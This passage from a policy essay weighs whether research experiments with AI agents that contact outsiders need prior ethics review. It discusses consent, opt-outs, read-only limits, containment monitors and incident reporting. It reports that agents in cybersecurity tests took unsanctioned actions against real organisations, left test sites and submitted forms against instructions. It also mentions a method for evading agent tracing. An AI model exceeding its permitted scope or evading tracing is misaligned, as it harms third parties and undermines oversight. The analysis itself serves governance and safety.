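Existing policies mostly point towards more review. The University of Michigan, where ZMap began, added questions about AI to its ethics application in May 2026, according to its *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. The document's examples include agentic AI, meaning systems that take several steps with external tools. Researchers there must get approval before they change how a study uses AI. NC State University says its review board will regulate human-subjects research in which researchers design the AI to interact with a participant or manipulate a participant's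 environment, among other cases.

Both policies apply only to research with human subjects, so they might not cover the charity study. If the researchers studied the reactions of the charities' staff instead, the same 500 emails would probably need review.

The closest thing to a rulebook for agent experiments comes from a company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wrote them after its models had entered real systems during such tests. The main ones are:

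- The test runs in a sealed environment without internet access, and the tester verifies the settings before every evaluation.
- The tester first lets the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are allowed, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
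- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the run.

When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong. This is a form of prior review, although a company carries it out. Scanners rely on behaving well towards third parties, but none of the published practices requires an agent to identify itself to outsiders or honour an opt-out. Anthropic relies instead on keeping the agent away from third parties.

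### Arguments for the rule

A board can waive individual consent and still examine a study, so prior review remains possible at the scale of the internet, where individual consent is not. One researcher interviewed by Amin and colleagues estimated that getting consent for a full scan would mean contacting 60,000 network administrators and waiting a few years for the answers. The impossibility of consent is also a weaker argument against review in smaller studies. A team that wants to write to 500 charities could ask a charity association first, or recruit volunteers.

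Boards often decline to review this kind of work anyway. Chen and colleagues tested AI search tools mainly on their own websites, but also checked their findings on live ones. They fetched only front pages, without logging in, and only from sites whose robots.txt allowed both their downloader and the AI services' page fetchers. The downloader identified itself as an academic tool. Their board confirmed that the study involved no human data and did not require review.

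The library survey closely resembles this check, and exempting it from prior review would lose very little. But a board might also find the bug-report study outside its remit, even though that study could take up 50 hours of volunteers' time. Such a finding is not evidence that a study is harmless, because the board has not assessed the risks.

Delay is a more serious problem for agents than for scans. According to Binksmith, AI Village usually gets a new goal every Monday, and its organisers add each new frontier model from the leading providers. If a board took a month to approve each goal, the project could not continue in its present form.

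However, a board can approve a set of tools instead of every goal. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an AI system that designed and ran psychology studies. The research team obtained ethics approval beforehand and confined the system to the tools that the approval covered. The system could have launched studies by itself, but a person checked and launched the first one, which had 288 participants. AI Village could similarly seek one approval for work that stays on its own computers and another for contact with outsiders.

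Boards can also miss the main risk. One of the researchers interviewed by Amin and colleagues recalled a censorship study that made people's browsers try to open blocked websites. This might have endangered people in countries with harsh penalties, but the board apparently saw no problem because the study caused them no psychological distress. Identification would not have helped much either, since an explanatory web page does not protect someone whose government has already recorded the visit. The example supports having technically competent reviewers more than it supports having none. Amin and colleagues mention one proposal for this, "federated ethics boards", which would share responsibility among institutions.

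The practices also take little effort, at least for scanners, and people without a board can adopt them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) came from independent researchers who had no institution and therefore no ethics review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also came from a team without access to a board. It tested permission settings on 113 consenting people in a simulation that touched no real accounts. For such teams, a published standard would be better than nothing. They need the proposed rule most, but it would work least well for them because they have no security staff to carry out the check it requires.

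Finally, complaints give researchers information that no committee has. After the Christmas email to Rob Pike, Binksmith admitted in a reply quoted by Willison that the reception had been "more negative than we would have predicted". In the 2015 study of mail servers, a complaint led the team to a software bug that it had not found in its own tests.

Complaints arrive only after the contact, though. A review board can learn from them without waiting for a large experiment to go wrong. It could let the charity study send 20 emails, read the replies and then decide about the remaining 480. One scanning project went through approval in stages like this.

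### Objections to the rule

The most basic objection is that a study can follow rules of conduct and still not be worth doing. Durumeric and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own scanning practices. An agent could identify itself perfectly and still send 500 charities an offer that is useless to them.

Supporters of the rule could reply that supervisors, funders and peer reviewers already judge whether research is worthwhile. But all three groups mostly consider its value to science, while the charities bear part of the burden. Peer reviewers also usually see a study only after it has run. The objection is weak for the library survey, because five page requests place almost no burden on a library, but it is much stronger for the other two experiments.

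Rules of conduct can also miss a problem specific to one study. If the bug-hunting agent reports a security flaw on a public tracker, attackers may read the report before anyone has fixed the program. The agent could do this with a correct label, within its limits and without contacting anyone who had opted out. A reviewer who knew the field would ask how the agent will tell security flaws from ordinary bugs and report the flaws privately.

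Another objection is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will do. When Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

These agents were working on a hacking task with some safeguards disabled, so an ordinary research agent would probably misbehave much less often. But the figures show how easily a small trial can mislead. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, 10 in 122, the probability that ten trial runs would all go well is:

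(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

A team that tested its agent ten times would miss the problem about 40% of the time, and with 30 tests it would still miss it about 8% of the time.

A committee cannot predict an agent's actions either, but reviewers can ask useful questions without predicting anything. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there. A short checklist could have caught this omission. An instruction might not have stopped the agents, so a reviewer should also ask what software would end a run that left its scope. The proposed rule could require the same software, so this objection supports technical limits more than it supports a committee.

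Voluntary compliance is also inconsistent. About half of the scanners that Kasama and colleagues could identify had no effective opt-out. Those scanners risked little, however, whereas a team that broke the proposed rule would lose its exemption. That threat works only if someone is likely to notice a breach. An institution could test its teams much as the Japanese researchers tested scanners, by opting out a few of its own email addresses and websites and checking whether the agent contacts them anyway.

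The last objection is that some sound research can't be done if every visit is labeled. For example, researchers who want to know whether companies treat AI agents worse than human customers need some unlabeled visits. The proposed rule would still allow such studies but would require them to go through review.

A discontinued experiment on Reddit shows how much can depend on that exception. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments that undisclosed AI accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The experiment ended after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. Labelling the accounts as AI would have removed the deception, but it would also have made this a different experiment. The analysis suggests that guidelines for such forums may need to include consultation with the community, disclosure of AI authorship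 and a ban on impersonation. An opt-out for individual users does not let a community object to a study as a group.

Researchers may also overestimate how often they need to hide. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) examined whether the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, use misleading designs when people ask for their own data. Such companies might well want to block an auditor, but the team refused to disguise its agent, did not try to get around CAPTCHAs and counted blocked visits as failures. It covered fewer sites as a result but could still do the study.

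### Alternatives to the rule

A person could approve every contact, as the AI Village team now does. For the charity study, reading 500 emails at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. For the bug reports, the person would have to reproduce each bug, which might take 15 minutes. This would move the 50 hours from the volunteers to the team that wants the data, without reducing the total. The main weakness of this approach is that the approver usually belongs to that team. It also does not suit the library survey, because nobody could usefully approve 10,000 page requests one by one.

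Another option is to contact only people who have opted in. The psychology studies run by an AI system did this by recruiting through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research. Volunteers may not react as other people would, but that matters little for bug reports, because whether a bug is real doesn't depend on whether the project invited the agent.

Researchers can also build their own websites and keep the agent on them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) used this approach, with university approval, to study how sites can recognise agents. Researchers watched the agents by hand and were ready to stop them, yet in extremely rare cases an agent still left the test sites and visited someone else's. They found no active harm, but the example shows that a test site needs a network block around it as well as an instruction telling the agent to stay.

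A mixed rule would let teams begin light, read-only work on the strength of the scanning practices alone, and require review before an agent writes to a website or contacts anyone. The rules would treat the three experiments as follows:

| Rule | Library survey | Bug reports | Charity emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, opt-out and limits only | May start | May start, even if most reports are wrong | May start, and charities can refuse only after the first email |
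| Prior review of everything | Waits, with little benefit | Reviewers can require private reports of security flaws | Reviewers can begin with 20 emails |
| Approval of each contact | Impractical | A person reproduces every bug first | A person reads every email first |
| Recipients who opt in | Slow, and biased towards willing libraries | Works well | Works, but replies may be untypical |
| Researchers' own test sites | Cannot show what real libraries publish | Can measure accuracy on known bugs | Can test the agent with actors, but not real charities' needs |
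| Mixed rule | May start | Needs review | Needs review |

The mixed rule fits the evidence best. It exempts the kind of study that boards already decline to review and that places little burden on third parties, and it keeps review for actions that take people's time or may mislead them. Reviewers can also combine it with the other alternatives. For example, they could ask the bug-report team to measure accuracy on its own test site first, and then to approach only projects that have opted in.

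However, the boundary between reading and writing needs a careful definition. The agent in the data-broker study filled in online forms but always stopped before submitting them. That seems close to reading, but some websites save what a visitor types before the visitor presses "submit". A safer definition would count as writing anything that changes what another person or system stores, displays or has to deal with.

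Software can enforce a rough version of this. Web browsers normally use a request called GET to fetch a page and another called POST to submit a form. A team could give the library agent a tool that sends only GET requests, has no passwords and contacts only the 2,000 listed sites. Some sites still act on a GET request, for example when someone opens a link that confirms a subscription. The tool would also need to reject such links, or fetch only addresses that the team has listed.

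Telling an agent to read without writing would not be enough, because it may submit a form anyway, as in the government website case Fortune reported. Under the mixed rule, a team could claim the exemption only if its agent had no means of submitting a form.

Read-only work can do harm too. A scan can reveal the addresses of hidden services, and an agent could gather scattered facts about a private person into a profile. The exemption should therefore exclude studies that collect personal or otherwise sensitive information, even if each request puts little load on the server.

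### Who could enforce it

Host institutions have the most direct control, because they employ the researchers and often provide the network and the money. Michigan's ethics application shows that they would need few new procedures. A university could add a question about whether an agent can act outside the team's own systems, and send any study for which the answer is "yes" to its security staff as well as its ethics board. Michigan already allows its board to recommend consulting security staff.

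It also helps if the institution knows about an experiment in advance. One participant in Amin and colleagues' study accidentally scanned a server that criminals used to control hijacked machines and that law enforcement was watching. The resulting questions reached other parts of the university. The matter was easier to settle because the researcher had told the institute about the scans beforehand.

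Host institutions have no authority over independent researchers, and a company or non-profit that runs its own agents would be overseeing itself. Network and hosting providers can act against some of these teams, as they did when hosting providers locked Rapid7's accounts over its scans. But a provider sees only traffic and complaints, and usually cannot tell whether an agent has contacted someone on the team's exclusion list. It may also close an account over a single mistaken complaint. Providers are better suited to stopping obvious abuse than to judging whether a team has kept its promises.

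The companies that supply the models may have more influence. Anthropic could ask outside testers to commit to its practices because they needed access to its unreleased models. Suppliers may also be able to trace an agent that carries no label, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to do this with their help. It recommends that only authorised parties be allowed to request a trace, and that each request be reviewed through the supplier's abuse or legal process before anyone acts. These safeguards matter because a false match could expose an innocent customer. The paper also describes how an adversary can avoid being traced by rewriting or discarding inputs. The method is also unavailable when a team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because there is no supplier to ask.

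Complaint desks would handle most of the everyday work. One participant in Amin and colleagues' study usually answered complaints within 24 hours. An agent's complaint desk should be able to stop the agent without asking the researchers, who may be asleep or reluctant to lose a day's data. If the desk can only forward emails, the agent may keep running until Monday after someone complains on Friday evening.

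Even a fast complaints desk cannot help until someone notices the problem. The AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but nobody discovered the false police tip for two months. Researchers therefore need to monitor their agents themselves, because the people affected may not know they have anything to complain about.

### What to report after an incident

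The team should tell the people affected first. If an agent has sent false information that someone might act on, the team should tell the recipient the same day, even if it does not yet know why the agent sent it. This should include people on the exclusion list. They asked not to hear from the agent, but they need to know if it has contacted others in their name or put false information on their website.

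The team should then undo what it can. Chan and colleagues propose two kinds of shared systems for this stage, one that lets people report incidents and one that rolls back an agent's actions. A team can withdraw a bug report or close an account, but it cannot give back the time someone spent on an email. If the agent sent false claims to several people, each of them needs a correction.

A public report should follow, with enough detail for other teams to learn from it:

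- what the agent did, when, and which model and tools it used
- how many runs there were in total, and in how many something went wrong
- what the team had told the agent and which safeguards were on
- how the team discovered the problem, and how long it took to stop the agent and notify those affected
- what has changed since.

The AI Security Institute's account meets much of this standard. It gives the number of runs, which many incident reports omit, as well as the number of failures. The institute also ended the tests, quarantined the environments, and published a 35-page technical report that discusses five possible contributing factors.

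A serious incident calls for an outside investigation, because the team that made the mistake should not be the only judge of it. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. METR received access to employees, who may share confidential information with it, and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. A university could not arrange such an investigation for every unwanted email, but it could ask a security researcher from another department to read the logs.

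Public registers can make such reports easier to find. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view. Readers can learn from the entry that something happened, but it cannot replace the team's own account. A register for research agents should also accept reports from recipients, since a team may not know about an incident or may prefer not to publish it.
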